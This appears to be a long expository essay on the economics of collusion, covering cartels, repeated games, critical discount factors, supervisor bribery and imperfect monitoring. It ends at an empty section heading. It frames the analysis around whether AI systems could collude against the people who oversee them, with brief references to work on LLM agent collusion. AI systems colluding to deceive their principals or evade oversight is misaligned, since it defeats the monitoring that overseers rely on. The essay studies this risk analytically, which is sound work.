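# Why collusion is hard to sustain: the economics of cartels and auditors, and how far it applies to AI systems

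## What colluders have to achieve

Collusion is joint action that benefits the members of a group at the expense of someone outside it, such as a buyer who pays too much or an employer who receives false reports. The best-known example is a cartel, a group of competing sellers that agrees to raise prices or restrict output. If a cartel works perfectly, its members together earn as much as a monopolist would.

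Competition authorities call the plainest cases of collusion hard core cartels. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation, uses the term for competitors who fix prices, rig bids, restrict output or divide up markets among themselves. All 38 respondents to its survey (37 countries and the European Union) said that such cartels are illegal in their jurisdiction, even without proof of harm. All of them also run leniency programmes, which spare or reward the first member to report a collusive arrangement, usually by cancelling or reducing its fine. Because price-fixing agreements are illegal, a seller whose partner breaks one cannot sue, so colluders have to enforce their agreements themselves.

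Collusion is explicit when the members communicate and reach an agreement, and tacit when collusive conduct arises without either. The economist Joseph Harrington gives the example of two neighbouring petrol stations: one raises its price well above the competitive level, and the other matches it. Both may understand that a price cut by either would end the arrangement, though they have never spoken. US lawyers call this conscious parallelism. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) explains that it is legal, while explicit collusion is a crime. There is a grey area between the two, in which a firm publicly announces its pricing intentions and its rivals follow without replying. Harrington counts that as tacit collusion too, in a wider sense of the term.

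Economists have mostly ignored the distinction. They use models to study whether a high price can last once sellers have reached it, and how sellers reached it makes little difference to the answer.

### The temptation in a single round

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why collusion is difficult. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Defecting means breaking a collusive arrangement for one's own gain, by undercutting the agreed price or reporting the others. Economists writing about cartels usually call this "cheating". In the original story, police interrogate two suspects separately, and each can confess or keep silent. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, in an entry for Econlib, an online economics library, retell it with two makers of similar soft drinks. Each chooses a high or a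 low price without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars a month.

| | Seller B charges the high price | Seller B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A charges the high price | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 12 |
| Seller A charges the low price | A earns 12, B earns 7 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

If seller B charges the high price, seller A earns 12 by undercutting and only 10 by matching. If B charges the low price, A earns 9 by matching and only 7 by charging the high price. The low price is therefore better for A in both cases. A choice that is best whatever the other player does is called a dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetric, the low price is dominant for B too. Both sellers charge it and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had charged the high price.

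The low-price outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only his own choice. In the bottom right cell, a seller who raises his price on his own earns 7 instead of 9. The top left cell is not an equilibrium, because either seller can move from 10 to 12 by cutting his price. The competitive benchmark is the price that results when each seller maximises his own profit in a single round, and collusion means holding the price above it.

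When players have dominant strategies, playing them is always a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium does not require dominant strategies. If undercutting paid 8 instead of 12, a seller who expects a high price should charge a high price (10 beats 8), and a seller who expects a low price should still charge a low one (9 beats 7). This altered game has two equilibria, and the sellers could end up in the worse one because neither trusts the other to charge the high price. This is a coordination failure, in which a group ends up with an outcome that is worse for everyone because no member can count on the others to choose the better one. It is a milder problem than the prisoner's dilemma because trust is enough to solve it. In the original table, a seller who is sure that his rival will charge the high price still gains 2 million by undercutting him.

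### What repetition changes

Real sellers meet more than once. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, so what they do today can be rewarded or punished later. Dixit and Nalebuff calculate the effect for their two firms. Undercutting for a month earns the defector an extra 2 million. If the other firm then charges the low price too, the defector earns 9 million a month instead of the 10 million it would have earned by colluding. Two months of retaliation cancel the gain, and anything longer leaves the defector worse off than if it had kept colluding.

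This treats a million next month as worth a million now, but nobody values the two quite equally. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff today. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) tie it to the interest rate for a firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely. If that rate is 1 per cent a month, a euro next month is worth about 0.99 euros today. A manager who expects to lose his job soon may act on a much lower discount factor.

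With a discount factor of 0.9, the two months of retaliation cost the defector 0.9 plus 0.81 million, or 1.71 million in today's terms. That is less than the 2 million gained, so defection pays after all, and the other seller needs a third month of retaliation to deter it. With a discount factor of 0.5, even permanent retaliation would cost only 1 million in today's terms, so no threat available in this game would hold the price up. Collusion can be an equilibrium here only if the discount factor is at least two-thirds. Economists call this minimum the critical discount factor and use it to measure how hard collusion is to sustain. Anything that raises it makes collusion harder.

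Repetition helps only if the players do not know when it will stop. If both can foresee the last month, both charge the low price in it because they have no later profits to protect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last month can then change the outcome of the last, so they defect in the second-to-last month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Dixit and Nalebuff add that people often cooperate in the early rounds of a game of fixed length. They suggest that players may be unsure of the number of rounds, or may exploit the chance that another player is irrationally nice.

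Even where the arithmetic allows collusion, patient sellers may not collude, because charging the low price every month is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient they are. The folk theorem is a general result that sufficiently patient sellers can sustain any level of profit between zero and the joint maximum. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists can list an industry's possible equilibria but cannot yet say which one its firms will reach, or whether it will be collusive.

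### The three problems of a cartel

A cartel therefore has to do more than resist temptation. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of empirical studies, identifies three problems that cartels face from the day they form.

The members first have to agree on terms. They must choose the price, decide how much each member will cut its output, and divide the profit in a way that they all accept as fair. A single price is rarely enough. As the economist George Stigler pointed out, buyers of an identical product differ in how much they order and how urgently they need it, so a cartel that wants the full monopoly profit has to agree on a schedule of prices. Standard models skip this step by assuming that every member's plan is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sellers who meet in a hotel room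 might get close to that, but a petrol station owner who has just raised his price and is watching the sign across the road knows much less about his rival's plan.

The members must then prevent defection. The price that makes the cartel worth joining also makes undercutting it profitable, and *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats detecting secret price cuts as the central difficulty of all collusion. Monitoring is what members can observe of one another's conduct, and how accurately. Members must also be able to punish a defector they have caught, and Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions on the punishment. The defector must lose more from it than it gained by defecting, and the other members must find it in their own interest to carry the punishment out, since a threat doesn't deter members who expect no one to act on it. The second condition is easy to meet in the soft-drink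 example, because the punishment is a return to the low price, which each seller would choose in a single round anyway. A price war below the competitive level hurts the defector more, but the punishers also lose money, so they will fight it only if they expect to recover the loss later. Some cartels also use gentler instruments, such as side payments, which are hidden transfers that hold a collusive arrangement together. For example, a member that has sold more than its quota can compensate one that has sold less.

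Finally, the members have to keep outsiders from entering the market. A high price attracts new sellers, who are not bound by the agreement and can take customers by charging slightly less. The threat of entry also weakens discipline within the cartel, even before any new firm enters. Retaliation works by taking away future collusive profits, so if entrants are going to compete those profits away anyway, a member has little to lose by defecting now.

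### The inspector and the taxpayer

Collusion can occur outside markets. Suppose a tax authority sends an inspector to examine a small company's books, and she discovers hidden income on which the owner owes another 100,000 euros. The authority pays her a bonus of 10,000 euros if she reports it. If she files a clean report instead, the owner saves 100,000 euros and can share the saving with her. Any bribe between 10,000 and 100,000 euros leaves both better off, and the treasury bears the loss.

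The usual model of this kind of situation comes from the economist Jean Tirole. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three levels. The principal, here the tax authority, sets the rules and pays. The agent, here the owner of the company, is the one whose conduct is in question. The supervisor sits between them, learns things about the agent that the principal cannot see, and reports on them. Tirole's running example is a factory in which an engineer takes a sample of a worker's output, counts the faulty pieces and reports the number. He can easily report too few. If no money or favours could pass unseen between the engineer and the worker, the principal could simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, so that he would have no reason to lie. Hidden transfers make this ineffective, because the worker can secretly reward the engineer for lying. An auditor whom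 a bank sends to examine a firm is in the same position as the engineer, as is a foreman overseeing workers.

An agent can also pay a supervisor in advance to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from collusion in which the two misreport what she has found. A supervisor who is paid to stop looking need not lie about what she saw.

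The inspector and the owner face the first two problems of a cartel. They have to agree on how to divide a joint gain of 90,000 euros, and they must do it without witnesses. Neither knows at first whether the other is honest, so even raising the subject is dangerous. The owner also may not know how much the inspector has found, which makes it hard for him to judge what her silence is worth.

They also have to trust each other to keep the bargain. Suppose they agree on a bribe of 50,000. If he pays, she earns 50,000 by keeping her word and 60,000 by taking the money and reporting him anyway. If he does not pay, she earns nothing by staying silent and 10,000 by reporting. Reporting is therefore her dominant strategy, and his is not to pay, since paying costs him 50,000 whatever she reports. If they deal only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and she reports honestly because she earns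 more by doing so. If she inspects the same company every year, the prospect of future dealings can sustain the bargain, as it does for the two soft-drink makers. Tirole concluded that long relationships inside an organisation have a drawback for this reason, and he used this to explain why some corps of civil servants move from post to post.

The third problem hardly arises, since no rival inspector can come in uninvited. But the victim, the tax authority, is in a much stronger position than a cartel's customers. It sets the inspector's bonus and the length of the posting, and it can send a second inspector. Someone buying a soft drink usually has no such control over the sellers.

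### The question and the evidence

Colluders can deter defection if they are patient and well informed enough. Theorists showed this after many economists, following Stigler, had long held that collusion tends to break down on its own. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can readily prevent collusion among AI systems by giving them different objectives, knowledge and roles. The question is how far the economics supports him.

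Theory is one of three kinds of evidence on whether collusion can be sustained. It shows how patient players must be, and how much they must be able to observe, for collusion to be an equilibrium, and when it cannot be one. These results are only as reliable as their assumptions, and they seldom settle what players will actually do when both collusion and competition are possible.

Laboratory experiments can isolate causes, because an experimenter can add a third seller or hide the prices while keeping everything else the same. But they are artificial, because the players are usually volunteers who play for modest sums over an hour or two. Researchers now run similar experiments on pricing algorithms and on LLM agents, which are large language models that take actions, such as setting prices, over many steps. In these experiments, the subjects can be much the same systems that firms use.

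Records of cartels and corrupt auditors involve real stakes, but they mainly cover the cases that came to light. Stigler suspected that the literature exaggerates how often conspiracies collapse, because those that avoid ruinous price-cutting are less likely to be detected or reported. Levenstein and Suslow point out that prosecutors selected some of the samples in their survey, and that nobody knows whether the cartels that escaped prosecution were similar. Observations of released AI systems have the same weakness, because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish.

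## Theory: the temptation to cheat, and the effect of more or unequal members

We assume for now that every seller sees rivals' prices immediately. A cartel still has to keep its members from undercutting one another. Its success depends on how patient the members are, how many there are and how much they differ.

### The number of sellers

Suppose n sellers offer an identical product at the same cost per unit, and any one of them could supply the whole market. Buyers choose the seller with the lowest price. In a single round, competition drives the price down to cost, because a seller who charges more loses every customer to a rival who charges slightly less. Each seller therefore earns zero profit, which is the competitive benchmark.

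Now suppose that the sellers settle on a higher price, earn a joint profit of π in each round and split it equally. If anyone undercuts, they all go back to pricing at cost for good. Ivaldi and colleagues compare a member's two options. By keeping to the price, it earns π/n in every round. With a discount factor of δ, that stream is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to (π/n)/(1 − δ). By undercutting the others very slightly, it takes the whole market and earns practically all of π, but only once. It keeps to the price if

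(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

So the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n. It rises with n because a defector can win the same π however many members there are, while the share it gives up gets smaller. The last column of the table gives the equivalent interest rate, 1/(n − 1), above which collusion fails.

| Sellers | Share of each | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per round |
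|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.90 | 11% |

Since π cancels out, whether sellers can sustain collusion doesn't depend on the size of the market or how high they set the price. Sellers patient enough to hold the price a cent above cost could also hold it at the monopoly level. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the simple model. In more general models, moderately patient sellers can sustain some prices above the competitive level but not the highest ones.

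These thresholds are less demanding than they look, because a round lasts only as long as rivals take to respond. If sellers can change prices every month and borrow at 1 per cent a month, their discount factor is about 0.99, and roughly a hundred of them could collude. If they sell on two-year contracts instead, the discount factor per round drops to about 0.79, and five sellers are too many. So when a cartel of ten collapses in a market where prices are visible and change often, the small share each member receives is probably not the reason. Larger groups may also find it harder to agree on a price in the first place, as Ivaldi and colleagues believe, though they note that economists have written little about this.

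### Sellers who choose quantities

Some producers, such as mines, decide how much to bring to market and take whatever price results. A game theory chapter, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, works out the profits for n such firms when demand is linear, meaning that each extra unit sold lowers the price by the same amount. Competition now leaves the firms with some profit, so the condition for collusion needs a third number besides the profits from colluding and cheating. A member keeps to the agreement if

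δ ≥ (cheating profit − collusive profit) / (cheating profit − competitive profit).

With the soft-drink makers' profits of 12, 10 and 9 million, the formula gives the two-thirds found earlier. If each quantity-setter earns a profit of 1 per round while colluding, a firm that cheats by producing more earns (n + 1)²/(4n) for one round. After the cartel breaks down, each firm earns the reciprocal, 4n/(n + 1)², per round. Putting these profits into the formula gives a critical discount factor of (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

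| Firms | Profit from cheating once | Profit per round after breakdown | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The threshold rises more slowly for quantity-setters than for price-setters because cheating is less profitable. A price-setter that undercuts nine rivals multiplies its profit by ten. A quantity-setter with nine rivals only triples its profit, because its extra output pushes down the price of everything it sells. With two firms, the threshold is slightly higher for quantity-setters than for price-setters, because the punishment, a return to competition, costs the defector only 11 per cent of its collusive profit. In both kinds of market, the threshold approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

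Firms that fall short of the threshold can still collude by restricting output less. They can also punish defection more harshly. The MIT chapter describes a "carrot and stick" strategy in which all firms flood the market for one round after any defection, so that the price drops to zero, and then go back to colluding. A firm that refuses to join in sets off another round of flooding. If production costs nothing, then compared with a permanent return to competition, this strategy lowers the threshold for two firms from 0.53 to 0.125 but raises it for five firms from 0.64 to 0.80. The patience a cartel needs, its critical discount factor, therefore depends on the punishment as well as the market.

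### One equilibrium among many

The folk theorem covers repeated games in general. James Friedman proved a version of it in 1971. If an arrangement gives every player a higher average payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the single round, players who are patient enough can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin replaced this benchmark with a lower one, the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone. With three or more players, they needed a further condition ensuring that the group can reward and punish its members individually. Firms that set quantities can hold a rival's profit to zero by flooding the market, so they have equilibria in which every firm earns less than under ordinary competition.

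The soft-drink makers could also take turns undercutting each other, instead of always charging the high price or always the low one. Each would then earn 12 million one month and 7 million the next, or 9.5 million on average. This is also an equilibrium if they are patient enough.

The theory therefore rules out collusion below the critical discount factor, but shows only that it is possible above it. Economists often treat a higher critical discount factor as a sign that collusion is less likely. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that sellers who could collude often do, which the folk theorem does not establish.

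### Known endings and booms

All of this depends on the game having no known end. If both soft-drink makers know which month will be the last, collusion fails in that month and in every earlier one, which game theorists call unravelling. Unravelling requires the end date to be common knowledge and the single round to have only one equilibrium. The altered version of the game, where undercutting pays only 8 million, has more than one, so two sellers who trust each other can charge the high price right up to the last month.

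An uncertain ending does much less damage to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two sellers who face a probability ρ in each round that an outside inventor will drive them from the market. The sellers then behave as if their discount factor were δ(1 − ρ). With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 20 per cent risk, that is about 0.79, which is high enough for two sellers to sustain collusion but slightly too low for five. A steadily shrinking market has a similar effect. If it shrinks by a fifth each round, the next round's profits count for a fifth less, and so does the threat of losing them.

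Booms threaten collusion for the opposite reason, because today's profits are unusually large. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner made this argument in 1986, against the common belief that price wars happen in recessions. In Ivaldi and colleagues' version, demand in each round is above or below average by a fraction ε, with equal probability. A seller who undercuts in a boom gains more than usual but risks only average future profits. The minimum discount factor at which two sellers can always hold the monopoly price therefore rises from 1/2 to (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.6 if demand swings by 50 per cent. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.55 could still hold the monopoly price in slumps. To remove the incentive to undercut in booms, they would have to lower the price until together they earned roughly half of what a monopolist would.

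Predictable cycles make collusion even harder, because firms at the peak know that a slump comes next and that any punishment for cheating will come when there is less profit to lose. If booms and slumps of the same size alternate, the threshold is 0.63. This result does not always hold, however. Levenstein and Suslow cite work by Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak, who added a stage in which firms choose their capacity. Staiger and Wolak found that in industries where capacity is costly and often runs short, price wars come mainly when demand is slack.

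### Members who differ in patience

Some sellers may value future profits less than others do. A firm that pays more to borrow will care more about current profits, as will a manager whose salary depends on the current share price. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, studied price-setters who have different discount factors and can divide the market unequally.

Let member i have the discount factor δᵢ and receive a share sᵢ of the collusive profit π. It keeps to the agreed price if sᵢπ/(1 − δᵢ) ≥ π, so it needs a share of at least 1 − δᵢ. Less patient members therefore need larger shares. Because the shares must add up to 1, collusion is possible only if the minimum shares total no more than 1. Rearranging gives Harrington's result that the average discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/n. This is the same threshold as for identical sellers, with the average replacing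 the common discount factor.

Harrington considered only arrangements that stay the same from round to round. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, later proved that letting shares shift over time does not help sellers get below the threshold. They concluded that differences in patience do not in themselves discourage collusion.

Two sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.3 can collude, but not on equal terms. The patient seller needs at least 5 per cent of the market and the impatient one at least 70 per cent, which leaves 25 per cent to bargain over. With only half the market, the impatient seller would undercut at once. If its discount factor were 0, it would care only about the current round and would undercut unless it already had the whole market. The patient seller would still need its 5 per cent, so no division could satisfy both. Their average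 discount factor would be 0.475, just below the required 0.5.

The first pair would also have to agree on how to divide the market. In *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006), two sellers take turns making offers before they start to collude. An impatient seller is in a weaker bargaining position because it would rather settle now than hold out, but it also needs a large share or it will cheat. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.3, the second effect is stronger. By Andersson's formulas, the impatient seller gets 70 per cent of the market if its partner makes the first offer and 71.5 per cent if it makes the first offer itself.

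The same reasoning applies to a "maverick", a seller that competition authorities regard as likely to disrupt collusion. If two members of a three-firm cartel have discount factors of 0.9, each needs only 10 per cent of the market to keep colluding, so they can offer the third up to 80 per cent. Only a maverick with a discount factor below 0.2 would refuse, or accept and then cheat.

This result depends on the members being able to agree on unequal shares, which they do in Obara and Zincenko's model by communicating. Two petrol stations that have never spoken would find it much harder to work out that one of them should have 70 per cent of the customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers who must charge one common price and cannot adjust their shares. Each seller then has to be patient enough on its own, and unequal patience shrinks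 the set of collusive equilibria. The two results are compatible, because differences in patience are a serious obstacle to tacit collusion but a much smaller one for a cartel that can negotiate.

### Unequal costs and capacities

Unequal costs make collusion harder in two ways. The sellers may disagree about what to charge, since a firm with lower costs usually wants a lower price. Even when they agree, the low-cost firm has less to fear from a price war, because it can profitably sell at a price its rival cannot match.

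Suppose buyers will pay up to 10 euros, and one seller produces at 4 euros a unit and the other at 5.50. If they share the market equally at 10 euros, the low-cost seller earns a margin of 6 euros on half the sales. If collusion breaks down, it can take the whole market at just under 5.50 and still earn almost 1.50 a unit. By the formulas of Ivaldi and colleagues, this cost difference raises the critical discount factor from 0.50 to 0.67. Giving the low-cost seller a larger share makes it less tempted to cheat, but makes the other seller more tempted. The critical discount factor is lowest when the low-cost seller has 57 per cent of the market, but at 0.57 it is still higher than the 0.50 for sellers with equal costs. If the rival's costs were above 7 euros, the low-cost seller would earn more from a price war than from an equal split.

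Ivaldi and colleagues treat a better product like a lower cost, so in their example the high-quality seller is more tempted to undercut. Using a different model, *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (2018) finds that the supplier that would have the lowest margin under competition has the strongest incentive to cheat.

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003) point out in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* that limited capacity has two opposing effects. A seller that is short of capacity gains less by undercutting, but it is also less able to retaliate. When capacities are unequal, the large firm has more to gain from undercutting, and its rivals are less able to punish it. Imagine a market of 100 units with two sellers, one able to produce 90 and the other 60, and no production costs. If they divide the market in proportion to capacity, the large seller sells 60 units a round.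 If it undercuts, it sells 90 for one round, a gain of 30. Afterwards its rival can supply only 60 of the 100 units, so the large seller can still sell the other 40 at the full price, which is 20 fewer per round than under collusion. A discount factor of 0.6 is just enough to deter it from cheating. If each seller had 75 units of capacity, 0.5 would be enough. In general, the minimum discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, as long as the other firms together cannot supply the whole market. Once they can, only total capacity matters, and more of it makes collusion harder.

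Inequality can also help a cartel. Seven identical sellers with discount factors of 0.85 cannot collude, because they would need 0.857. Replacing one of them with a seller whose discount factor is a little above 0.9 raises the average enough to make collusion possible. The more patient seller can accept a smaller share, which leaves more for the rest.

In *Leader-Driven Collusion*, Ortner (2026) works out which arrangement such a leader would choose. In one of his examples, the leader has a discount factor of 0.92 and its six competitors have 0.9. At first the leader supplies every buyer, at a price that starts at 53 per cent of the monopoly level and reaches that level after six rounds. The competitors sell nothing during this phase, but they accept it because the share they expect later is worth as much as undercutting now. Eventually each competitor gets 10 per cent of the market, the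 least that will keep it from undercutting, and the leader gets 40 per cent. If demand fluctuates, the less patient firms get larger shares in booms, when they are most tempted to undercut.

A leader can also help sustain collusion in other ways. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, finds that the conditions for collusion among unequally patient firms are easier to meet when one firm sets its price first and the others follow. Levenstein and Suslow mention models in which a large low-cost producer cuts its output in bad times to keep weaker members solvent, a role some economists attribute to Saudi Arabia in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They add that a large firm can be hard to discipline if the rest of the industry is small. Firms that compete in several markets can also offset their differences if each has the advantage in a different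 market.

### Staying outside

A seller that dislikes its share can also decline to join the cartel. It breaks no agreement and still benefits from the high price that the members maintain. The phrase "4 are few and 6 are many", from the title of a 1973 article by Reinhard Selten, refers to how the number of sellers affects this choice.

A simple example gives the same numbers. Suppose demand is linear and a monopolist would earn 100. Cartel members announce how much they will produce and keep their word, and any outsiders then choose their own output. If four sellers all join, each earns 25, and one who stays out also earns 25, so none gains by leaving. If five all join, each earns 20, but one who stays out earns 25. If six all join, each earns 16.7. If one leaves, it earns 25, and a second then gains by leaving too, earning 11.1 instead of 10. The four who remain earn 8.3 each, which is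 less than the two outsiders earn and hardly more than the 8.2 that each seller would earn without a cartel.

Under a test that Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed in 1983, a cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Bos and Harrington (2014), in *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, apply this test to firms that set prices and have limited capacity. In their model, outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell all they can produce, and the members share the remaining customers.

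Whether a seller joins then depends on its size. Suppose that buyers want 100 units and the industry can produce 150. In a cartel of all sellers, each uses two-thirds of its capacity. A small seller with a capacity of 10 sells 6.7 units as a member and 10 as an outsider. Its departure raises the critical discount factor for the others only from 0.33 to 0.36. If a seller with a capacity of 50 leaves, the remaining members can produce 100 units but sell only 50, and the critical discount factor rises to 0.5. If the members' actual discount factor is 0.4, the cartel survives without the small seller but collapses without the large one. The large seller therefore has a reason to stay, while the small one can leave and still sell at the high price, unless the others would rather disband than let it go, a threat that Bos and Harrington also allow for.

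Antitrust enforcement gives small sellers another reason to stay out of a cartel. Bos and Harrington assume that each additional member, however small, makes discovery noticeably more likely because more people know about the cartel. A tiny firm adds this risk but little capacity. They find that the largest stable cartels lose their small members when a competition authority is active. Enforcement can make the smallest stable cartels either larger or smaller, and where it makes them larger, the collusive price can rise.

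## Theory: cheating that cannot be seen directly

Sellers who deal with industrial buyers rarely see one another's prices, so a rival may learn of a discount only by losing business. Stigler argued that cartel members therefore have to infer whether someone is cheating, because a lost sale may result from a secret discount or from bad luck.

### Bad luck or a secret discount

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, use dice to explain the problem. Six sellers have agreed on a price, and 60 buyers each want one unit a week. Since prices are equal, each buyer rolls a die to choose a seller. Each seller can expect ten customers a week, but chance alone will bring him fewer than eight in about one week in five.

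Suppose a seller loses one customer a week to a rival's secret discount. He can learn almost nothing from a single week's sales, because their standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around their average, is nearly three customers. He would need about 33 weeks of records before the total shortfall reached two standard deviations of total sales over that period. If he acts sooner, he may start a price war when no one has cheated, but waiting lets a cheating rival keep the extra profit for months.

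Colluding sellers learn little about secret discounts by asking customers. A buyer may reveal a discount in the hope that other sellers will match it, but he soon learns that discounts disappear when he talks about them. Some buyers also invent offers to test the sellers. A seller accused of cheating will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate.

Discounts to many small buyers are an exception, because rivals are likely to hear of at least one. If each discount has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a rival, the chance that a rival hears of at least one of n discounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 per cent for 100 discounts and over 99.9 per cent for 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartels to hold their price for small buyers even while members secretly undercut one another for large ones. He also expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every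 bidder then sees what the others bid. He expected it to work badly in construction, where the client for an office building may never return, so rivals have no pattern of repeat purchases to compare.

In other markets, sellers have to rely on statistics to detect price cuts. Stigler assumed that all sellers are the same size, that all buyers are the same size, and that a regular customer returns to the same seller with a fixed probability if nobody cuts prices. A seller suspects a rival when the seller loses at least one standard deviation more of its regular customers than usual and the rival gains at least one standard deviation more of those customers than its normal share. Chance alone produces this combination about one time in ten. Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take from each rival without arousing suspicion under this rule. The table gives the total across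 all rivals, as a percentage of the price-cutter's normal sales, for a market with ten buyers per seller.

| Sellers | 95% of customers return | 90% return | 70% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 23.4 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 33.6 | 51.2 |
| 10 | 37.8 | 48.6 | 73.8 |

Cheating is more tempting when there are more sellers, because a price-cutter can take a little from each rival without alarming any of them. Having more buyers makes it less tempting, since chance shifts in customers even out over large numbers. With ten sellers and 90 per cent of customers returning, the gain a price-cutter can make undetected falls from 49 per cent with 100 buyers to 22 per cent with 400. Sellers can also limit cheating by comparing records. If nine of the ten pool theirs, the tenth can gain only about 28 per cent unnoticed, though one of the nine may himself be cheating.

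Loyal customers help a cartel because an unusual loss of business is easy to notice. Secret discounts are safer to offer to buyers who often switch sellers, so those buyers get more of them. Carlton and Peltzman add that large orders have the same effect as disloyalty, because more sales then depend on each chance outcome. They also use the theory to explain why industrial buyers keep the prices they pay secret. If buyers could easily learn what their competitors paid, sellers could too, and secret discounts would be riskier to offer.

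Stigler's own evidence was thin, and he did not consider it strong support for his theory. In four US states, doubling the number of AM radio stations in a county was associated with advertising rates about 5 per cent lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. He regarded this as compatible with his theory, in which the number of rivals is only one of several influences. In the American steel market of 1939, discounts were largest on the products whose prices varied most from buyer to buyer.

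### Price wars that nobody caused

Stigler said little about what happens once sellers become suspicious. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) filled this gap with a model of firms that choose how much to produce. The market price depends on their total output and on random swings in demand. Each firm sees the price and its own output, but not demand or its rivals' output. When the price drops, demand may be weak or a firm may have produced too much.

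The firms follow a simple plan:

1. Each restricts its output for as long as the price stays above an agreed level, the trigger price.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, they all return to their competitive output for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the price does in the meantime.
3. They then restrict output again, and the trigger applies as before.

A firm that produces more than its share earns more today, but it also pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. The plan is an equilibrium if, for every firm, the extra risk of losing collusive profits in a war exactly offsets the gain from a little extra output. No firm then wants to overproduce. Weak demand will still sometimes push the price below the trigger and start a war, even though nobody has cheated.

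Each firm can work out what is most profitable for its rivals, so it attributes a low price to weak demand, not to cheating. The firms still respond by returning to competitive output. Once the others have done so, a firm does best by doing the same. And if the firms routinely overlooked low prices, overproduction would carry no risk, and they would all overproduce.

Green and Porter give a numerical example with weekly prices, a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a price war in any collusive week, and wars of ten weeks. Such a cartel colludes for 40 weeks on average and then fights for ten, so it has about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Because wars are expensive, the firms generally earn more over time if they don't aim for the full monopoly profit. If they restrict output a little less, they have less to gain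 from cheating, so rarer or shorter wars are enough to deter it.

This changes how an economist should interpret a price war. Suppose that prices in an industry fall sharply, stay low for some time and then recover, with no obvious change in costs or demand. On Stigler's view, a cartel has broken down and later re-formed. Some people concluded that competition authorities didn't need to intervene in such industries, since collusion there kept failing by itself. In the Green–Porter model, the same price wars keep a stable cartel together. They are the punishment that makes it worthwhile for firms to show restraint the rest of the time, and they would recur for as long as the cartel lasted.

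A price war therefore proves neither that collusion has failed nor that firms were colluding. Green and Porter's model assumes that firms sell an identical product in a stable industry and all watch the same imperfect signal. Cartel members who divide up territories or take turns winning public tenders can see cheating clearly, so the model doesn't predict price wars among them. Green and Porter acknowledged that few industries would fit their assumptions.

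They had also studied only one kind of plan. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the most profitable plan among all those that treat the firms alike, and found that it needs only two levels of output and two ranges of prices. The firms restrict output while the price stays in the first range. If it leaves that range, they switch to a higher output and keep to it while the price stays in the second range. The length of a price war is therefore no longer fixed, but depends on the price during the war.

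It is also best to make the punishment severe. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), a blog post with extracts from a survey by David Pearce, explains why. The firms can reserve a severe punishment for the prices that point most strongly to cheating. A milder punishment deters cheating only if more prices trigger it, and many of those prices result from ordinary bad luck. Porter had already found that, among plans like the one above, a permanent return to competition is often the most profitable.

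*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) extended the approach beyond cartels. It showed that, under certain conditions, players in an efficient equilibrium move only between extreme rewards and extreme punishments. Economists call this the bang-bang property.

### How noise limits the size of a cartel

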